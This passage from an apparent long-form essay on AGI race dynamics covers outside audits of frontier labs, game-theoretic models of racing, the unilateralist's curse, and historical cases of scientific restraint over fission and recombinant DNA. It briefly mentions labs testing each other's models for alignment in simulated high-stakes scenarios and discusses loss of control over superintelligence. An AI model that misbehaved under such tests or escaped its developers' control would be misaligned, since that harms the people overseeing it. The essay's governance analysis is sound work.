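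| Publication | Anthropic can't block a report and can remove only narrow categories of information | OpenAI may redact confidential material from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's version is weaker. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them much more. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, and nobody had a good answer.

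Even so, OpenAI seems to have changed its position. When METR (2026) reported on the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Apollo's terms are better than that. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to Anthropic, because the government was pushing in the same direction. Altman's pledge was a direct response to Anthropic's, but OpenAI presented the November agreements as a way of keeping its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six large companies had signed.

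The same problem affects the older evidence. In a safety framework, a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits a race to the top, but governments were asking companies for such policies during the same months.

Some good practices began outside Anthropic. OpenAI says it has supported outside testing of its models before their release, starting with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. That month, Anthropic was still describing outside evaluation as a plan for the near future.

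In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls it an easy decision for companies to take voluntary precautions and encourage others to follow. In later passages, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he reports that other companies have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI. Some have also copied Anthropic's use of classifiers, programs that detect and block answers about making biological weapons. Others haven't, and Amodei fears that companies will drop their classifiers to save money, since no law requires companies to keep them.

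Commercial incentives probably explain some of this pattern. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that training models on human ratings made them both safer and more valuable, so a rival has a financial reason to adopt the method. But a classifier costs money to run, and an embedded evaluator may see trade secrets. Both measures have been copied, but only by some rivals or only in part.

Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to be open about how they handle risk. This is the best example of its voice in policy, because these laws require other companies to do something Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic had earlier argued against SB 1047, another Californian safety bill, and that it wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its real safety policy. If a company that supported the law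 treats the legal document as a formality, less willing companies could easily do the same.

Overall, *s* seems to be greater than zero. Rivals have copied visible practices within months, usually in a weaker form, but there is little evidence about how much this has reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

### Judging one's own case

People deciding whether to found a laboratory also have to estimate *r*₁, the risk if they build the decisive system themselves. In the example, if the founders believe it is 0.12 but it is really 0.17, the limit on *a* is 0.75 percentage points rather than two. They would have no easy way to discover the mistake.

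Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 statement, objects that the statement never discusses incentives. He writes that founders, funders, employees and the company itself all stand to gain enormously from going faster, so a claim that they will resist needs a long justification. Anthropic did concede in the statement that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", though it was referring to its forecast of rapid progress. Mowshowitz says that Amodei "has to take this position" that careful work can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. A strong interest in believing something is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make the belief false.

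The evidence from OpenAI is more direct. In September 2017 two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman about their negotiations over a new company. They admitted that they hadn't pressed the question of who would control AGI because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions. OpenAI was less than two years old, and its founders had set it up partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship.

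Harlan Stewart, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has changed in a similar way. In 2023 the company said it should always act as if safe AI might be nearly impossible, unless it had enough evidence to the contrary. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would have to wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Stewart calls this reversing the burden of proof. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2023 statement was about Anthropic's own behavior, while Amodei's came in a passage about laws that would also bind people who doubt the danger.

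Amodei's public statements have since become more cautious. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and by the autumn he was arguing that the field had to slow down. A company that believed whatever suited its business would be unlikely to make that change, although a slowdown that also applied to its rivals would put the leader at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

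Tests by outsiders would be a better guide than anyone's sincerity. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models in simulated high-stakes situations, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned in these tests than a Claude model. One round of tests on models well short of AGI is weak evidence about *r*₁, but it does show that a company with a stronger reputation for caution doesn't always have the better-behaved model.

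### If nobody can align the system

Grace doubts that the builder's values matter much, for a reason close to Aguirre's. If a superhuman system will destroy humanity whoever builds it, the feelings of the people who switch it on make very little difference. In the model, *r*₀ and *r*₁ would then be nearly equal, so almost any acceleration would make entry harmful.

Anthropic accepted in 2023 that we might live in this world. It described three scenarios, in which making advanced AI safe is easy, difficult but achievable, or essentially impossible. It gave no numbers for them, so the numbers below are again only illustrative. They still set *q* at 0.25 and assume no copying.

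| How hard safety is | Risk if a rival builds it | Risk if the new laboratory builds it | Most that entry can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1% | 0.25 points |
| Difficult but achievable | 20% | 12% | 2 points |
| Essentially impossible | 90% | 88% | 0.5 points |

A careful builder helps most if making AGI safe is hard but possible. If safety is easy, even careless companies will probably manage it, and Anthropic agrees that the stakes of its work are then much lower. If safety is impossible, Anthropic says its job is to collect the evidence and warn people, so that the world's institutions can prevent anyone from building dangerous systems.

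A company that builds AGI to steer it would find it difficult to notice in time that it should stop. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that safe AI is impossible, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would find out. The company would have to recognise ambiguous evidence against its own business and then persuade its competitors to act on it.

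An outside evaluator may be better placed to give that warning, because it doesn't sell the models. METR's access to Anthropic also weakens the claim that safety researchers must build frontier models to study them. But METR can study them only because a developer gave it access, and the developer that offered the most generous terms was founded by people who feared AGI. Grace has doubts about the value of having the right people in the room, but she wrote that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

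## What does game theory say about control when there are many competitors?

The calculations about founding a new laboratory treated each developer's risk as a fixed number. In practice, a company decides how careful to be partly by watching its rivals, and they do the same. Game theory studies choices of this kind. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be terrible for everyone, so a race can end in disaster even if no participant wants one.

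Having more developers can make AGI development more dangerous in two ways. Competition may push every developer to take more risks. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who misjudges the risk, even if nobody is competing.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced what became the standard model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, a risk that doesn't depend on the losers' precautions.

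A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions helps a team as much as one extra point of capability, which is a lot if capabilities run from 0 to 1 and very little if they run from 0 to 10.

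The teams' choices depend on what they know. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

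*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams skimp on safety and the strong ones can be careful. The equilibrium safety level is *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its caution depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety level to *s* − *Δ*. The runner-up would then have a probability of *s* − *Δ* of building a working AI, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to it. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that level. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader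 takes a 70% risk of disaster.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, values chosen only for illustration:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for the real race, so only the direction of the results is informative. More teams generally mean more danger. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the best two teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so adding teams leaves the leader less room for caution. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then help, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, with *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5,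 going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Information makes the race more dangerous. In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because teams that know where they stand can tell when cutting corners would benefit them. But once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' sometimes reduces the risk. If both *μ* and *e* are 0.5, two teams run a 78% risk when each knows only its own capability, 67% when each knows both, and 50% when neither knows either. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case fairly described AI research in their day, since people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. The developers of 2026 are much closer to the fully informed case, at least for the models they release, because public benchmarks rank them against each other.

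Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. With five teams, halving *e* to 0.5 reduces the three risk figures from 60%, 67% and 67% to 20%, 44% and 45%. The paper therefore recommends building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and, above all, merging teams. OpenAI's founders did nearly the opposite in 2015, when they responded to high enmity towards DeepMind by adding a team. In their defence, the model does not include a team that is better than its rivals at making AI safe, or whose methods the rivals copy. All its teams face the same trade-off between caution and speed and differ only in capability.

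### One optimist is enough

Suppose nobody is racing, every developer wants only what is best for humanity, and each can decide alone whether to switch on a powerful new system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that somebody will still go ahead too often. Each developer estimates the value of the step with some error. If the step is harmful, most may see that it is, but one who badly overestimates its value can still take it. Bostrom and his colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the goods. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, but Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could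 do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of *n* independent actors goes ahead by mistake with probability *p*, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Actors | Chance that someone goes ahead if *p* = 5% | Error rate per actor that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 1.3% |
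| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 13 | 49% | 0.4% |
| 72 | 97.5% | 0.07% |

Thirteen organisations had trained a very large model by late 2025, and the 2020 survey listed 72 AGI projects. The 97.5% figure shows what would happen if the price of building AGI fell far enough for that many groups to afford it. It doesn't describe any real danger in 2020, because most of the 72 projects were far too small to build AGI.

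The 5% is also invented, and the true rate depends on how obvious the harm is. In the paper's example, the step does harm equal to one standard deviation of the actors' errors. Each actor then misjudges it about 16% of the time, and with four actors the chance that someone goes ahead is about half. If the harm were three standard deviations, each actor would misjudge it only about 0.1% of the time, and even with 72 actors the chance that someone goes ahead would be only 9%. The curse is worst for steps whose harm is hard to see beforehand. AGI currently looks like such a step, since informed people disagree so widely about it, but clearer evidence of danger would weaken the curse even if the number of actors stayed the same.

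The formula also assumes that the actors err independently. AI developers hire each other's staff, read the same papers and run similar tests, so their judgements overlap. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one errs would stay at 5% however many there were. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 23% for ten actors instead of 40%. But when the shared judgement is wrong, nobody is left to object. A shared financial interest in going ahead would also raise *p*.

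There is also a selection effect in who can act. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take a step only because they earlier judged it a bad idea. Similarly, researchers who think AGI is too dangerous to build rarely run companies that build it, so the people in a position to decide are more optimistic than researchers in general.

### Ways to lift the curse

The authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone becomes more reluctant to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways of following it. For five actors and a step with a harm of one standard deviation, the probability model gives these chances of going ahead by mistake:

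- 58% if any of them may act on their own estimate
- 16% if one of them, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all
- 3% if they take a majority vote
- 1% if they pool their evidence and act on the average estimate

Pooling information works best, but it requires rivals to share what they know, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. People may also still disagree after hearing all the evidence. A majority vote requires less sharing, but it works well only if the voters' errors are at least partly independent, since the majority will have any blind spot that all the developers share.

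Actors who can't communicate can still correct for the curse. Each should ask how good the step would look if everybody else had judged it to be bad, since that is the only case in which its own decision matters. Under the paper's assumptions, each of four actors should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at more than one standard deviation, rather than just above zero. This cuts the chance of a mistake in the example from about 50% to 9%. A step with a true benefit of one standard deviation would still go ahead 94% of the time, because any one of the four can take it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, therefore argues that the curse affects people who fail to allow for it and isn't a flaw in collective action as such. But to make the right allowance, an actor must know roughly how many others there are and expect them to do the same.

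People can also defer to the group without changing their minds. The paper's phrase for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. National law moves the same problem up a level, because the step then depends on the country with the most favourable opinion of it. Voting doesn't stop a country that ignores the result. Suppose four of five countries agree to accept the result, and the fifth wants a vote but will go ahead whatever happens. There is a case for excluding the fifth, according to the paper, though that wouldn't stop it from going ahead. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also suggested institutions that make such situations rarer. For AGI, limits on the supply of chips would do this by reducing *n*.

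*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, historically, acting alone has mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much important progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that a push towards independence did them good. Society could also have survived most of the mavericks' actions if they had turned out badly, but it could not survive the catastrophe that safety-minded people fear from AGI.

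The same arithmetic applies to agreements. If a treaty needs ten signatures and each country has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 40% of the time. But large numbers can also help with safety research, because there, unlike with a pause, one success is enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that if a single state solves alignment and shares the solution, others will probably adopt it, since no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons for much the same reason. If ten groups each had a 5% chance of finding a safety method that everyone wanted, there would be a 40% chance that the world got it.

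### A race need not be a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If that is right, promises to slow down are worthless without outside enforcement. A small game, again with invented payoffs, shows that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the players think AGI is.

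Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, they get 3 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each has an equal chance of getting 4 or 1, for an average of 2.5. But if either races, a disaster occurs with probability *d* and leaves both with −10 instead.

If the rival slows down, slowing down too gives 3, while racing gives 4 × (1 − *d*) − 10 × *d*, or 4 − 14*d*. Racing is therefore worse when *d* is greater than 1/14, or about 7%. If the rival races, the disaster may happen anyway, so racing is always better than falling behind.

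| Chance of disaster | If the rival slows down: slow / race | If the rival races: slow / race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2.5 | Both race |
| 5% | 3 / 3.3 | 0.45 / 1.9 | Both race |
| 10% | 3 / 2.6 | −0.1 / 1.25 | Both slow down, or both race |
| 20% | 3 / 1.2 | −1.2 / 0 | Both slow down, or both race |

Above 7%, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each will go after a rabbit if they expect the others to leave. Each side wants to keep an agreement that the others are keeping but doesn't want to be the only one keeping it, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the others.

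If *d* is 10%, a developer should slow down only if it thinks its rival is at least 77% likely to do the same. If *d* is 20%, a 40% likelihood is enough. Greater danger makes cooperation easier, provided both sides believe in the danger. A developer that puts *d* at 3% will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that knows this will race too, even if it puts *d* at 20%.

Trust is much harder with more rivals. Suppose one racer is enough to produce the bad payoffs, and the rivals decide independently. With *d* at 10%, a developer facing four rivals needs to think each of them 94% likely to slow down. With twelve rivals, it needs to think each 98% likely. About five companies were close to the frontier in 2026, so four rivals is realistic for now. A treaty to prevent AGI for good would have to work with twelve or more.

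*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, reaches the same conclusion with a more general rule. If not building gives both sides zero, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the chance of doom exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad doom would be. The threshold is 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Several heads of AI companies have publicly put the chance of doom at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could hold. A commenter objected that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as the only chance of escaping death, which would make *W* enormous for that leader.

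The trust required depends on enmity, or how bad it would be to lose to a rival, but the threshold doesn't. If losing were worth −5 instead of 1 in the two-player game, the trust a developer needs at *d* = 10% would rise from 77% to 91%, while the threshold would still be 7%. Warnings about what a rival would do with AGI therefore make each side less willing to risk being the only one that keeps an agreement, though they don't make an agreement impossible. *Who's Driving?* (2025) suggests that the fight for control might matter more than who wins it, just as passengers who fight over a steering wheel can crash the car before it gets anywhere.

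For states, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing defeat themselves. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, then a race towards it could provoke a war between great powers, end in loss of control, or undermine liberal democracy in the country that wins. They call the situation a trust dilemma and favour international cooperation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, are more cautious despite their title. Their two countries face a prisoner's dilemma only if

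(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Here *A* and *B* are the payoffs for building AGI first and second, *x* is the chance that a careful country still beats one that accelerates, and *c* is the shared harm from a risky AGI. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 2.4. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if they estimate *c* to be below 2.4, and in a game of trust if they estimate it to be above. When *x* is high, a careful country has less to fear from a rival's acceleration, so the dilemma is milder.

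### When the players choose more than once

Real developers choose again every few months. In ordinary game theory, repeated choices make cooperation easier, because a player can punish a broken promise in the next round. But if everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma breaks down. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so players lose nothing by defecting in the one before it, and so on back to the start. AGI differs from both cases, because its arrival ends the game but nobody knows when that will be.

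Abraham and colleagues therefore add a probability *w* that a round passes without AGI, in which case both countries collect the ordinary returns on their AI investments. If the countries keep to a fixed policy, mutual caution holds when

((1 − *w*) / *w*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

where *C* is a country's return per round when both are careful and *F* is its return when it accelerates alone. The first factor is 0.11 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the current round and 4 when it has an 80% chance. So while AGI seems far away, the ordinary returns decide the matter, and as it gets close, everything depends on whether the prize for winning seems larger than the shared cost. If the prize seems larger, an agreement that held for years can break down just when it is most needed. If the cost seems larger, the agreement gets easier to keep.

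*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms with different levels of capability that risk a disaster if they exceed a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. In the "pacing" pattern, the follower always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Tied firms pause together unless they are too far above the threshold. A leader may thus have good reason to pause alone, contrary to the common view that a pause is pointless unless everyone joins.

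Pacing is easier to sustain in this model when safety research is fast, the danger is high and the firms are patient. But when the risk of disaster rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing is also an equilibrium, even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can. Fast safety research therefore doesn't guarantee that the firms will pace themselves.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, by contrast, the race was safest when nobody knew any team's capability. The teams in that model choose once and can't make agreements, so they use information only to decide how cautious to be. Firms that choose repeatedly also need it to see whether a rival has paused. Armstrong and colleagues warned in a footnote that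 secrecy could make it harder to build trust. Since companies already know roughly where their rivals stand, more openness about unreleased models would probably do more good than harm.

The conclusion about the number of competitors has held up better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a 2026 finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed.

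All these results assume that players calculate well and want the same sorts of things. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested how people and language models play a repeated AI race. In each round, a company chose either a safe option, which cost money and moved it forward one step, or an unsafe one, which moved it forward one and a half steps but added to its own risk of a setback. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end won a prize. The language models tended towards extreme policies, while people varied more. If real executives vary as much, a developer can't predict what its rivals will do by working out what a rational company would do. The variety also makes the unilateralist's curse worse, since a mixed group is more likely to include someone reckless.

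### Unequal leads, monitoring and enforcement

Most of these models treat the competitors as equals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two identical players who learn about safety at the same rate, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race. A lead changes the trust game. Suppose one developer would win 80% of the time if both raced. If *d* is below 3%, it prefers a race to mutual slowing, so its rival's offer to slow down would not persuade it. At *d* = 10%, the leader needs to be 84% sure that its rival will slow down before it does so itself, while the rival needs to be only 57% sure of the leader. The leader is therefore harder to persuade to join an agreement, even though its participation matters most. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, the leader is more willing to pause because its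 own advance creates much of the danger.

The race model, the curse and the trust game also leave out monitoring. In the trust game a developer either races or slows down, while a real company can do some of both and dispute what counts as racing. But even simple inspections could change the game. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat early enough for its rival to start racing too. The cheat then expects 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get if both slowed down. If inspectors caught more than two-thirds of cheats in time, mutual slowing would be an equilibrium even if both developers thought AGI was perfectly safe. Mutual racing would still be an equilibrium too, so somebody would have to persuade both developers to slow down.

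An outside authority that can punish racers would do more. In the trust game, a developer whose rival is racing gains at most 1.5 by racing too. If racing carried an expected penalty of more than 1.5, such as a fine of 3 with a 60% chance of being caught, slowing down would be the best choice whatever the rival did. Developers would no longer need to trust each other, and the penalty would work as well with thirteen companies as with two. It would also stop an optimist who believed that going ahead was good for humanity, as long as he cared about the fine. But the authority would need power over every developer that could build AGI, including those in other countries, and no group of researchers has that power.

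## Have scientists controlled a dangerous technology before?

Physicists and biologists have also tried to restrain their own fields without any power to punish those who went ahead. In 1939 two laboratories failed to agree to keep a result secret. In 1974 molecular biologists on both sides of the Atlantic stopped certain experiments because eleven American colleagues asked them to in a letter. So the number of parties who must agree doesn't by itself determine whether restraint succeeds.

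### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about this possibility in 1933. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only among a few trusted countries. Leading physicists in Britain thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science.

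The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the question urgent. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons, and just two groups were testing whether it did. Szilard and Enrico Fermi were at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot led the group in Paris. When Szilard first raised secrecy with Fermi, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

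Szilard wrote to Joliot in February 1939, mainly to say that he might send a cable later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. Szilard sent no cable, and in March Joliot's team reported that fission releases neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority decision to hold back Columbia's papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, as did Niels Bohr, though he doubted that the plan would work.

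Joliot refused because he believed in open science and expected that copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. He also didn't believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An inaccurate American press release had also led him to think the main result was already out. The plan failed because of the trust problem in the stag hunt, even though very few laboratories had to agree.

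Szilard wanted Columbia to keep its results secret even though Joliot was publishing his. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to agree to secrecy, because Columbia could read his results and he couldn't read Columbia's. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide, thought secrecy was now hopeless, and Columbia published. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Their paper helped to start official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

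Physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, and the Americans stopped in 1940. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but agreed when Pegram asked. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it.

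In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the editors of scientific journals. Breit, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, proposed that they send him papers on fission before printing them. They agreed, and within weeks his group of physicists controlled what Americans published about fission. Scientists whose papers the group withheld would eventually get credit under the original date. The government took no part, as an admiral had told the scientists in April to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

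Breit's committee controlled who learned about fission but didn't try to stop anyone from building a bomb. Szilard had drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the United States to build one before Germany did.

### The scientists and the bomb, 1945

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the American bomb was nearly ready. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* against dropping it on Japan without warning. The seven authors, including Szilard, worked at the project's Chicago laboratory. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first, because they thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. They also said that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

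Franck and his colleagues wrote that fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for building an American one so quickly. By the time they learned that Germany was apparently far behind, the project no longer depended on that fear to continue. Altman's plan for OpenAI relied on a similar prediction about a rival, and the physicists' experience shows that people can act on such a prediction for years before they learn whether it was right.

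Five days later, a panel of four senior scientists on the project gave the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), Compton, Lawrence and colleagues saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems that the bomb raised. A committee of senior officials agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*.

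Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until August. An assistant then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Groves had also polled the Chicago scientists. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* reports that 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan and another chance for Japan to surrender before the bomb was fully used. Even if the scientists had all agreed, they could only have given advice, because the government had paid for the bomb and owned it.

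### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Pollack feared that the virus's genes would end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put the work on hold, but by 1973 others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

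In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking for a moratorium until an international conference could assess the risks. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the moratorium covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the moratorium.

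That is a surprisingly good result for a voluntary rule. If 100 laboratories had decided independently, each would have needed a 99.3% chance of complying for there to be an even chance that all of them would. They probably didn't decide independently. Molecular biologists were a close-knit profession, judged one another's grant proposals, and knew that the pause would last only until the conference.

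The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. About 150 people, mostly scientists, agreed over some loud objections to resume the work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in July 1976, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains them. The physical precautions ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers on the way out. For riskier experiments, laboratories also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside.

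Scientists had written most of the policy, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of American projects and could withdraw its support from anyone who ignored the rules. It also funded some European laboratories.

It also helped that the danger turned out to be small. Berg and Singer report millions of experiments in 20 years without any documented harm to public health, and the NIH relaxed its rules as the evidence came in. We therefore don't know whether the rules would have survived a long conflict with commercial interests. Those interests already existed in 1975, because Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), one of the organisers knew about the application but kept quiet. He feared people would think the scientists wanted rules only so that they could lift the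 moratorium and make money.

### Did Asilomar keep the public out?

Several historians think Asilomar succeeded partly by avoiding the hardest questions. Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, says the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to exclude questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), says the meeting concentrated "on the means, not the ends". In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) thinks Asilomar's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves.

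One participant's recollection supports the critics. Alexander Capron told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists to take the lead, or others would step in who were less well informed and less "solicitous to the scientists' enthusiasm for the field". Taking the lead evidently appealed to the scientists partly because it would keep outsiders from writing the rules.

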